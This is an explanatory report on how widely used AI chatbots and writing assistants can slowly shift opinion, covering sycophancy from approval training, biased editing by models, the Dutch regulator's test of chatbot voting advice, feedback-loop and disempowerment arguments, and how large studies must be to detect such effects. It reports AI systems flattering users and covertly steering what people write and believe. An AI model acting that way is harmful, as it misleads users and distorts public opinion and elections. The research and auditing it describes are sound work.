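# How the influence of widely used AI systems builds up through use, and whether regulators can detect it

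## What it means for influence to build up through use

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, edit text and give advice to very large numbers of people. Each runs on a large language model, a program that a company trains on a large amount of human writing and then adjusts until people find its answers useful. Using such a system can change what a person believes, values or does, and how an institution makes decisions. This influence may be good or bad. It builds up through use when it grows, without anyone intending it, because many people use the same system, return to it repeatedly, or work in institutions that share it. A regulator cannot detect this just by reading the system's answers, because each answer may be acceptable on its own.

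*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who mildly favours AI in schools and writes a short post calling it a possibly useful tool. The user clicks "Improve my post", and the platform's model returns a livelier text that urges readers to embrace AI and revolutionise education for every student. The user publishes it. Nobody has lied, the post breaks no rule, and the user approved every word. But if the same model pushes millions of drafts in the same direction, the public will appear more enthusiastic about AI than the people who wrote the drafts are. LinkedIn offered a feature of this kind for more than two years.

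The same researchers measured this push by giving nine models from five families human-written posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve each author's voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each post before and after the models edited it. Models from every family shifted the posts in consistent directions. A consistent tilt towards one view, option, style or group is called a lean. One of Google's Gemma models moved posts in favour of every topic tested except atheism. Automatic classifiers did the scoring and the posts came from old datasets, so the experiment shows how the models change text, but not what users would accept or what readers would believe.

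Accumulation differs from persuasion campaigns, deliberate misuse and single incidents, which are more familiar problems. A persuasion campaign has a sponsor who wants the outcome, and an investigator can look for the sponsor's money, accounts or instructions. Deliberate misuse has a culprit. A single incident, such as a leak of private data or one dangerous answer, leaves a record that somebody can inspect. Accumulation may have no sponsor, no culprit and no single output that is clearly at fault. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, similarly describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, spread over many agents and without a single defining event. These categories can overlap. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that a long pattern of use can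 contain recognisable incidents. And if a company discovers that its system favours one side and keeps it that way because it likes the effect, it is running something closer to a persuasion campaign.

### How use adds up

The simplest way for influence to build up is by reaching more people. A bias in a system's answers reaches everyone who uses the system and, through what they publish, people who never use it. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, the law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026) distinguish cases where scale means more of the same harm from cases where it creates a new kind of harm. They give the example of manipulative web design, which may harm each visitor so little that a court looking at one visitor would consider the harm trivial, though the total across all visitors can be far from trivial.

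Influence can build up through one person's repeated exposure to an assistant. Li and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing forbidden. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep confirming the same account, and if the product has a memory, it can carry its earlier interpretations of the quarrel into later answers. They present this as a hypothetical scenario worth testing.

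Influence can also build up when many institutions use the same system, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can normally apply to another. If every employer screens applications with the same model, the others are likely to make the same mistake and shut the applicant out of a whole career, even though no single employer has done anything worse than before.

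Feedback can strengthen all of these. Within a conversation, a person's next question partly reflects the last answer. Over time, people publish text that AI systems wrote, and companies collect that text to train later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced a volatile, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the exchanges, newspapers wrote about them, and the material entered the training data for later models. Llama 3.1, which a different company built, now falls into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The character's spread was unplanned and did little harm.

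*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models when a loop of this sort leads users to a false belief. In the model, one AI adviser and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user takes private measurements, tells the adviser their current belief, and gets back a pooled belief. Users treat the pooled belief as independent evidence even though it already includes their own opinion, so each round counts the same evidence again. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the adviser's. Everyone's belief converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but if it is greater than 1, the group settles on a false value with growing confidence. With 100 users, this happens even when both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

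That threshold looks alarmingly low, but people may give less weight to a group's opinion as the group grows, and the model leaves out fact-checking and whatever AI systems learn from sources other than human opinion. Qiu and colleagues also looked for evidence in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped abruptly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but in other cases it rose. A new release can also change who uses a product and for what, so the drops are consistent with the feedback account but don't establish it.

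### Two small models

Answers that are each acceptable can add up to a measurable bias, because an error they share does not average out. Suppose that N people each ask a system for an estimate, and that each answer misses the truth by a shared amount b plus a random amount with standard deviation σ. The average miss is then b plus a random remainder with standard deviation σ/√N. If σ is 1, the remainder has a spread of 0.1 for 100 users and 0.001 for a million. A shared error of b = 0.01 is therefore a tenth of the random spread for 100 users, but ten times the spread for a million. No single user could notice this error, and neither could a reviewer who reads a few dozen answers.

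This assumes that everybody receives the same b, which may not hold if assistants personalise their answers. An assistant that flatters each user pushes people on opposite sides in opposite directions, so the average can stay the same while the two sides move apart. It also assumes that the random misses are independent of one another, and it covers only the answers, not how much of them people take in or pass on to others.

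Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled how an AI system's influence spreads as people pass opinions on through a social network. Each person gives weight λ to their original opinion and the rest to what their contacts appear to think. The AI system edits every statement between them, moving it a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a position of its own. If λ is the same for everyone and the pattern of influence is balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the system's one-off bias multiplied by (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)). With m = 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9 when λ = 0.3, but about 0.6 when λ = 0.6, so the final shift can be larger or smaller than the one-off bias. In simulations on a real Twitter follower network, with 60% of users adopting the editing tool, the shift reached up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Nobody has observed such amplification on a live platform, and the result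 depends heavily on how strongly people hold to their original opinions.

Now suppose one person uses a system many times. Each use shifts their opinion by e, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next use. After n uses the total shift is e(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), which tends to e/(1 − r) as n grows. With e = 0.01, measured in standard deviations of opinion across the population, the results are as follows.

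| Fraction r that persists to the next use | Shift in the long run | Uses needed to reach half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 69 |

These values are illustrations, not measurements. A change of one standard deviation would be enormous, and the bottom row mostly shows why the formula shouldn't be taken too far. The push probably weakens as a person comes to agree, and some people will get irritated and move the other way. Persistence surely depends on the days between uses as well as the number of uses. Friends, newspapers and experience also affect people's views, and few people ask about the same subject every time. Still, r determines whether the effect in the table is 0.01 or 0.10, and an experiment that lasts one session can estimate e but not r.

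### How a lean arises without intent

Training data is one source of a model's leans. A model reproduces regularities in the text its developer collected, including which opinions appear often and in what tone. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar leans in models from different families and suggest overlapping internet data as a possible reason. They also found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinion a model gives when asked directly and the direction in which it edits other people's posts. Atheism was the exception. The models expressed a favourable view of it but tended to edit posts against it, so a developer who checked only the stated opinion would have missed the lean in the editing.

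Defaults are another way influence builds up. When users ask for a good first programming language or a sensible way to word a complaint without specifying further, the system's most frequent answer becomes the standard suggestion. Operators also set defaults through standing instructions that users do not normally see. X, formerly Twitter, publishes the instructions for its "Explain this post" button, which uses the Grok model to add context to a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran these instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 explanatory claims. The share of claims supporting the author's stance was 35% on pro-choice posts and more than half on pro-life posts. They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. Without the guideline that asks for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", no statistically significant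 bias remained. The sample is small and another AI model judged the claims, but the comparison traces the bias to a single guideline that does not mention abortion. The audit could not determine whether anyone at X foresaw the effect.

Training on user approval produces a different bias. Developers collect people's ratings of answers and adjust the model towards answers that rate well. If raters like to hear that they are right, this training favours sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This can happen even if every rater judges honestly and no engineer asks for flattery. Li and colleagues cite research by Sharma and others which found that training of this kind can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones.

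### Three accounts of slow harm

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, which they attribute to safety work's focus on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see. First, the harms are less noticeable, because a dangerous answer can be saved on file while a slow change in someone's confidence leaves no such record. Second, their cause is hard to establish. If a person grows lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may be a cause of the loneliness, a response to it, or both. Third, they are hard to measure, because researchers studying change over time must choose an outcome, a baseline and a duration, and an average may hide a subgroup that came to harm. Theirs is a position paper without new data, and they add that low visibility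 shows neither that the harm is absent nor that it exists.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a larger claim. She contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which advanced AI destroys or cripples humanity in one abrupt event, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. Her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and loss of rights. It includes a good deal of deliberate misuse, some of it by criminals and bioterrorists, and ends in catastrophe. Influence can build up through ordinary use without either, and a regulator could have good reason to act on a slant in medical or voting advice even if it would never cause a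 collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Wages, for instance, have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the loss of control in one system spreads to others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion. This "gradual disempowerment" would end in a permanent loss of human influence over society, and possibly in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and history, and do not measure how far the process has gone. But they do identify a change that a test of persuasion would miss, since a ministry that lets a model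 draft its decisions has changed how it decides even if no official's opinions have changed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes matters worse. Their societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real ones argue, organise and legislate against things they dislike. The criticism is fair to both accounts overall but slightly too harsh on the details. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries during the decline, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, then argue that pressure on one system undermines resistance in the others. The correction Jedlička expects is also harder when influence builds up unseen, because somebody must detect the change before people can organise against it.

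### Is it harm, and does it last?

Advice is meant to change minds, and its influence can be good, as when someone asks about a rash and then sees a doctor. Li and colleagues accept this and note studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. A finding of influence therefore doesn't establish harm until someone specifies the bad outcome and what to compare it with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the world with the system to a world without it, or to a world with a more responsibly designed version. The second comparison is often more useful to a regulator. Hardly anyone proposes to abolish writing assistants, for example, but it is easy to imagine one that polishes prose without strengthening the opinion. A consistent lean in a system's answers is not necessarily a fault either, since all its answers to a settled factual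 question should favor the same conclusion.

Effects may also fade or cancel out. If they fade quickly, r is near zero and repetition adds almost nothing. The evidence so far is short-term and mixed. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which sycophantic AI affected advice-seeking, and a four-week trial in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect. Averaging cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove a shared bias. Reach also depends less on persistence than repetition does. An edited post stays on the platform after its author has forgotten the edit, and a rejected applicant remains rejected.

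If rival systems leaned in different directions, competition might offset leans that averaging cannot. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this with three models from competing companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded) on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. With that correlation, averaging the three models leaves about 92% of the spread of a single model's errors, compared with 58% if the errors were independent. The correlation probably overstates what the models have in common, because Spiro measured every error against the same outcome, and any two cautious forecasters would be surprised by the same events. But it is consistent with the similar leans that Tsirtsis and colleagues found across model families, and together the two findings give little reason to rely on competition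 for diversity.

People also draw on other sources, and AI systems may hardly influence experienced people. Spiro looked at 179 questions that stayed open on the forecasting site Metaculus before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Human forecasts did drift towards the models' answers, but the general movement of opinion towards the correct outcome accounted for the drift. This result offers limited reassurance, since the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and its subjects were unusually skilled. Other sources also protect people less once they pass through the same AI systems. For example, someone who distrusts chatbots and prefers to hear from friends may be reading posts that a chatbot edited.

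### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why new technologies are hard to govern. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). In his account, change has become slow and expensive by the time the need is clear. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, change becomes expensive because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and because those with an interest in its continuing obstruct control.

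When influence builds up through use, the dilemma gets worse, because the use that makes an effect large enough to detect also makes people dependent on the system. In a product's first weeks, there is almost nothing to measure. A few years later there may be plenty, but by then it is difficult to find comparable people who have not used the system, and offices have rebuilt their routines around it. The dilemma is less severe for software in one respect, because software is easy to change. X could delete a guideline in an afternoon, and LinkedIn has already discontinued its post-improvement feature. But neither step changes the posts that people have already published or reverses their effect on readers.

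## Testing whether a system leans one way and whether its users follow

A regulator who wants to act before people come to depend on a system can start by collecting its answers, which anyone with an account can do. Testers first check whether the answers lean one way. If they do, the testers run an experiment to learn whether the lean changes what users think, write or do. This order saves money because asking a chatbot a few thousand questions costs far less than running an experiment on people. It also lets the experimenters know in advance which change to look for.

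### Testing a system from outside

Outside testers send questions to the product, record the answers and compare them with a baseline chosen in advance. They do not need access to the model or to the company's records.

The questions should reflect what people ask the system to do, because a lean can differ from one task to another, as it did for atheism in the tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues. A common shortcut is to give a chatbot a political questionnaire. In an early example mentioned in IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, German researchers gave ChatGPT 630 statements from Dutch and German voting aids. Such a test shows a model's stated opinions, but not how it will advise users or rewrite their letters.

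Testers then vary the wording of each question and what the user reveals about themselves. If they change one detail at a time, they can attribute any consistent difference in the answers to that detail. They ask each version more than once because a chatbot's wording is partly random, and they start a new conversation each time so that earlier messages don't affect the answers. In a Dutch test that IO+ describes, Google's Gemini changed its voting advice partly in response to the chat history. Testers should also use the same product as the public, with its web search and standing instructions, because the model alone may behave differently.

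Repeating a question cannot make up for having too few different questions. Suppose testers give a chatbot Q different user profiles, R times each, and count how often it recommends a certain party. The variance of the resulting share is roughly B/Q + W/(QR), where B measures how much the answers differ between profiles and W how much they differ between repeats of the same profile. If, for example, B = 0.15 and W = 0.09, then with 1,500 answers in total, testing ten profiles 150 times each gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points, while testing 1,500 profiles once each gives about 1.3 points. The first test would measure the chatbot's answers to those ten profiles very precisely but provide little information about its answers to other users.

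### The Dutch test of voting advice

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, also coordinates the country's oversight of algorithms and AI. Eight days before the general election of 29 October 2025, it published a test of four chatbots as voting advisers. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) name them in *Fact check* as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat.

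*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), describes the design. The AP built profiles of voters whose views matched those of particular parties, using political statements from two established online voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. It gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked each for its top three parties, and checked whether the advice fitted the party behind the profile. News accounts differ on the size of the test. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report 200 profiles for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 profiles.

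According to the press release *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the share was above 80%, so if all four gave equal numbers of answers, the other three must have averaged just under half. Four smaller parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

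DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) splits the total into about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. An auditor who placed every recommendation on a left-right scale and took the average would have found only a slight tilt to the right, because the two parties largely cancel out. The chatbots leaned away from the centre and towards the dominant party on each side. The AP calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, and the test revealed it only because it recorded which party the chatbots recommended for each profile.

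Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model predicts likely words, so it may pick the party that seems a safe choice for someone on that side of politics. It may also fail to distinguish parties with similar programmes. Neither explanation requires anyone to have intended the bias, and International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, reports that the AP considered the bias clear but not deliberate. But this doesn't explain why the chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little media coverage, surprisingly often. An outside test can show that such a pattern exists without showing what caused it.

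In the test that IO+ describes, the user asked which party would be good for the Netherlands, without saying what "good" meant. ChatGPT named D66, a progressive liberal party, in three-quarters of cases. Grok usually recommended the centre-right VVD, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to advise. These results are compatible with the AP's, because the AP asked a different question and gave the chatbots a full set of political positions. A chatbot's political lean therefore depends on what it is asked, and no single number describes it. The AP's profiles were also more complete than what most voters would type, so its 56% may not match the share that real users saw.

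The problem extends beyond Dutch politics. An analysis in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots tend to favour certain parties when someone asks how to vote, and the researchers advised against using them for voting advice.

### What counts as neutral

The AP judged the chatbots by whether they matched each profile to the right party. If each of 15 parties supplies the same number of profiles, accurate matching should put any two parties first in about 13% of cases combined. In the chatbots' answers, two parties exceeded that share by about 43 percentage points.

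Neutrality could instead mean naming parties in proportion to their support, but that standard suits a forecast better than advice. A voter who agrees with a farmers' party on every issue gains nothing from learning that another party is more popular. Under that standard, the excess would fall to about 23 points if the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, the two parties forecast to win the most seats, had a third of the vote between them.

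The AP's benchmark is also open to dispute. Somebody has to choose the 30 or so statements in a voting aid and decide how to count the answers, and for local elections the parties help StemWijzer select statements. A different list could favour different parties. The AP replies that StemWijzer and Kieskompas interpret party positions in a way that others can check, whereas outsiders cannot trace why a chatbot recommended a party. This shows that the voting aids are accountable, which is a good reason to trust them more, but it doesn't show that they are neutral.

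Michel Schimpf, who helped build the chatbot Wahl.Chat for Germany's 2025 election, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that no information is free of bias. His team designed the chatbot to rely on party manifestos, attribute each claim to the party that made it, and indicate when a party had taken no position. This makes its sources clear, but a manifesto is a party's description of itself and may differ from how the party votes.

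A chatbot could also refuse to recommend any party, as Copilot did. The AP wants this to become the rule, and van der Burgt compares it with the way chatbots already decline to help people build improvised weapons. But a refusal that covered all political questions would also remove useful explanations. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, found that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot that explained political terms, and to feel better informed afterwards. He would let people ask about parties but not ask for a recommendation. This seems better than a broader refusal, because it removes the recommendations, which the AP showed to be faulty, and keeps the explanations.

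A regulator can run tests before this dispute is settled. It can publish the results against several baselines and see which conclusions hold under all of them. The AP's main finding holds whether the baseline is equal treatment of the parties or their share of the vote. Whether a difference of two or three points between left and right counted as a lean would probably depend on the baseline.

### How quickly a test goes out of date

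An outside test shows how a product behaved when the testers used it. The company can later replace the model, rewrite the standing instructions or change which websites the product searches, often without changing the product's name. The resulting change in behavior can be large, as when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering.

The AP tested chatbots again before the municipal elections of March 2026. Local parties typically win about 30% of the votes in these elections, but fewer than 1% of the chatbots' recommendations named one, NL Times reported. The chatbots apparently still neglected smaller parties after several months of updates. The two tests cannot show whether the neglect had become better or worse, since they covered different elections and parties.

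Repeated testing also shows whether a company's remedies work. Providers had told the AP that they were taking steps to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but the AP found that these steps often failed. Other products can have the same problem. One Dutch voting aid, keus.nl, runs on Anthropic's Claude. In written answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the minister warned that such systems remain unreliable even under very strict instructions.

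To track a lean over time, a regulator would have to put the same questions to each new version. The regulator should keep some of them secret, because a developer who knows the test can correct those answers and leave the lean in place everywhere else. Testers also need to know which version they are using, but people outside the companies often see only a name such as "ChatGPT".

### Whether users follow

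A system's lean may not affect its users, since voters can ignore bad advice and writers can delete a slanted sentence. To find out whether it does, researchers randomly assign some people to use the system and others to a control group that does the same task without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the system.

The choice of what to measure also matters, because an assistant may change what people write without changing their opinions, and the text will still reach readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes readers' impressions of a writer and of the writer's views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) measured both text and opinion. They asked 1,506 people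 to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that argued for one side. Independent judges saw the assistant's position in the posts, and a survey afterwards found that the writers' opinions had shifted as well.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could accept them with the tab key. The suggestions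 came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour standardised tests. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without the tool.

On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. If opinions in the sample had a standard deviation of about one point, the difference is about half a standard deviation, or about fifty times the illustrative value of e = 0.01 for a single use. The tool also had a stronger effect than the fixed list, so reading the arguments cannot explain the whole effect.

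About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Seeing a suggestion may be enough to shift an opinion. This evidence is weaker, though, because these people put themselves in this group by rejecting the suggestions, and the first experiment did not record anyone's opinion beforehand.

To fill that gap, the researchers surveyed 1,097 people weeks before the second experiment's writing task, then randomly gave each person one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 made the suggestions, which leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. The views of people who used the tool moved towards the side it favoured, while the control group's did not. The effect appeared on several topics and in both political directions, so it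 is unlikely to be peculiar to the debate about school tests.

A majority of users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. A regulator would therefore learn little from asking users whether a product had changed their minds, or from waiting for complaints. The researchers also told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, so a general notice that AI may be biased is a doubtful remedy. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might work if it appeared next to each biased suggestion, but the experiments did not test this.

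These experiments measure how susceptible people are to a bias that the researchers planted, not the effect of an ordinary product. The planted suggestions pushed one way on a contested issue throughout the task, whereas an everyday assistant mostly completes sentences about routine matters such as deliveries and meetings. Nobody has shown that the effect is proportional to the strength of the lean, so we can't assume that a lean a tenth as strong would shift opinion by a twentieth of a point. A weak lean might have almost no effect, or it might provoke less resistance than a strong one and shift opinion more than a proportional estimate would predict.

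There is still some reason to think ordinary leans work in a similar way. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, found that writers stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ones the AI suggests. This can happen whether or not anyone planted a bias. The assistant then influences which points writers consider, even if they judge each one carefully.

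### Repeated exposure in the laboratory

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot studied what happens when people interact repeatedly with a biased system. They showed participants groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. An algorithm trained on earlier participants' answers, which leaned slightly towards "sad", exaggerated that lean.

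New participants first completed 150 trials alone and showed little bias by the end. In the next 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the algorithm's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them, but in only 0.3% of those where it agreed. Although they usually kept their own answer, the answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's gradually moved towards "sad". They had picked up an amplified version of a small human bias from the algorithm. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the algorithm's picked up less bias.

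The experiment shows influence accumulating over repeated use, which a test with a single essay cannot show. But people have little at stake in judging whether 12 unfamiliar faces look sad. Their opinions about abortion or immigration are tied to friends, experience and identity, and may be much harder to change. The research also found that accurate algorithms improved people's judgements.

People may keep a system's bias after they stop using it. In the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified tissue samples in a simulated medical diagnosis. Those who had worked with a biased AI made the same kind of error when they later worked alone. In the earlier model's terms, the fraction r that survives until the next decision was above zero, at least within one session. This matters for any safeguard that relies on a person checking the system,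 because using the system may already have changed how that person sees the case.

A slant can also weaken a prejudice. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 wrote short descriptions of characters, and people chose traits for male and female characters. People made more stereotyped choices when the descriptions reinforced gender stereotypes, but this tendency reversed when the descriptions challenged them.

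Experiments with unaltered models are rarer. Glickman and Sharot ran one with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator. White men made up a far larger share of its pictures of financial managers than of the actual profession. After seeing such pictures, participants were more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. Because the bias was already in the product, this is better evidence about ordinary use than an experiment with a planted bias. However, the experiment tested only one stereotype and a judgement that people made soon after seeing the images.

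Studies in which researchers instruct a model to persuade people give a rough upper bound on the effect one conversation with an ordinary assistant might have, but not on the effect of hundreds of conversations.

### What happens over weeks

Neither experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the new opinions lasted, or whether more sessions would have moved people further. Researchers could test this by giving one group a single session and another group two. In the simple model of repeated use, one session shifts opinion by e and two sessions shift it by e(1 + r), where r is the fraction of the first session's effect that survives until the second. Dividing the two-session shift by the one-session shift and subtracting 1 gives r. For example, if one session shifted opinion by 0.50 points and two sessions shifted it by 0.75, r would be 0.5. Varying the gap between the sessions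 would show how fast the effect fades.

Few trials have lasted for weeks, and most of those have not measured whether users follow a system's lean. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT with nearly a thousand people, published in 2025. The researchers varied whether participants used text or voice and what kind of conversation they had, and measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but this does not show that the chatbot was responsible, since lonely people may talk to it more.

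Every group used ChatGPT, so this null result comes from comparing versions of the product and does not show what people would have been like without it. The trial also did not test whether participants' political or moral opinions drifted. The three-week study of sycophantic AI that Li and colleagues cite found an effect on advice-seeking rather than on opinions, so neither trial supplies a value of r for beliefs.

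### Combining the two steps

A clear lean can justify action before anyone has measured its effect on people. A voting adviser that sends supporters of small parties to the wrong party is defective, much as a scale that reads too high is defective even if no customer has yet overpaid. The AP could therefore reasonably warn voters and ask companies to stop their chatbots from recommending parties. It went further when it said that the faulty advice directly affected the integrity of elections. Its test showed that the advice was distorted but did not measure whether anybody voted differently.

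The experiments on writing assistants make such an effect more plausible because they show that people can absorb a slant without noticing it, but they do not measure how large the effect would be for voting advice. A user who asks how to vote knows the answer is a recommendation and may examine it more critically than a suggested half-sentence.

To estimate the size of the effect, a regulator needs to measure both how the system leans and how often users follow it, for the same product and the same task. Suppose a test found that a chatbot advises 90% of a small party's supporters to vote for another party, and an experiment found that 5% of people who receive such advice change their vote. Then about 4.5% of the party's supporters who ask the chatbot would switch. The total effect would also depend on who asks. According to the AP's February 2026 report, 11% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34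 use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the whole population, so a party with young voters would be more exposed.

The most informative experiment would randomly assign people to the product as sold, a version without the lean, or no AI, and question them again a month later. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the lean, and comparing the first and third would measure the product's overall effect. Outsiders can sometimes build the version without the lean themselves by deleting the guideline that causes it, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with X's published instructions for Grok. A harder problem is that ordinary leans are likely to have small effects. An experiment as large as that of Williams-Ceci and colleagues would usually miss a shift in opinion of a twentieth of a point.

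## Finding a small effect in a whole population

A shift in opinion that is too small for an experiment to detect can still matter when it affects millions of people. EU law requires online platforms to publish their monthly user numbers. If using a service with 159.1 million monthly users raised the share of them who answer yes to a political question from 50% to 51%, about 1.6 million more people would answer yes. That could decide a close referendum, but an ordinary opinion poll would almost certainly miss the change.

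### How large a study must be

To find the shift, researchers would compare users of the service with a control group. Any two groups differ a little by chance, so the study must be large enough for a real difference to stand out. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, and they want an 80% chance of finding one that does. That chance is the study's power. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the number of people needed in each group is about

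n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, written as a proportion. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of an evenly divided yes-or-no answer. Because the formula divides by d squared, halving the effect quadruples the required sample size.

| True difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
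|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.2 points | 980,000 |

With 1,000 people in each group, about the size of a normal poll, the smallest true effect that a study would usually find (the minimum detectable effect) is 6.3 points. If the true effect is one point, the study has only about a 7% chance of a statistically significant result. An observed difference would have to be at least 4.4 points to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the effect more than fourfold, and about one in nine would show an effect in the wrong direction. Even if the study found no significant effect, the service might still have changed the answers of several million people.

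A yes-or-no question doesn't record how strongly people hold a view. Even a scale that measured this perfectly would only reduce the number of people needed in each group from 39,200 to about 25,000, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve.

### When almost everyone is a user

These figures assume that the groups are the same size and that people were randomly assigned to use the service or not. If half the population used AI tools, a survey would need about 78,000 respondents in total. If only 5% were non-users, it would need about 413,000, because the small number of non-users limits the precision of the comparison. If only 1% were non-users, it would need about two million.

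People who still avoid AI probably differ from users in age, work and attitudes to technology, and a larger survey does not remove those differences. If the differences alone made non-users three percentage points less likely to answer yes, and AI use raised yes answers by one point, even a survey of the entire country would show a four-point gap. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about, but to find a one-point effect they would have to get the total adjustment right to within a fraction of a point. It is also becoming harder to say who counts as a non-user because search engines and office programs include AI.

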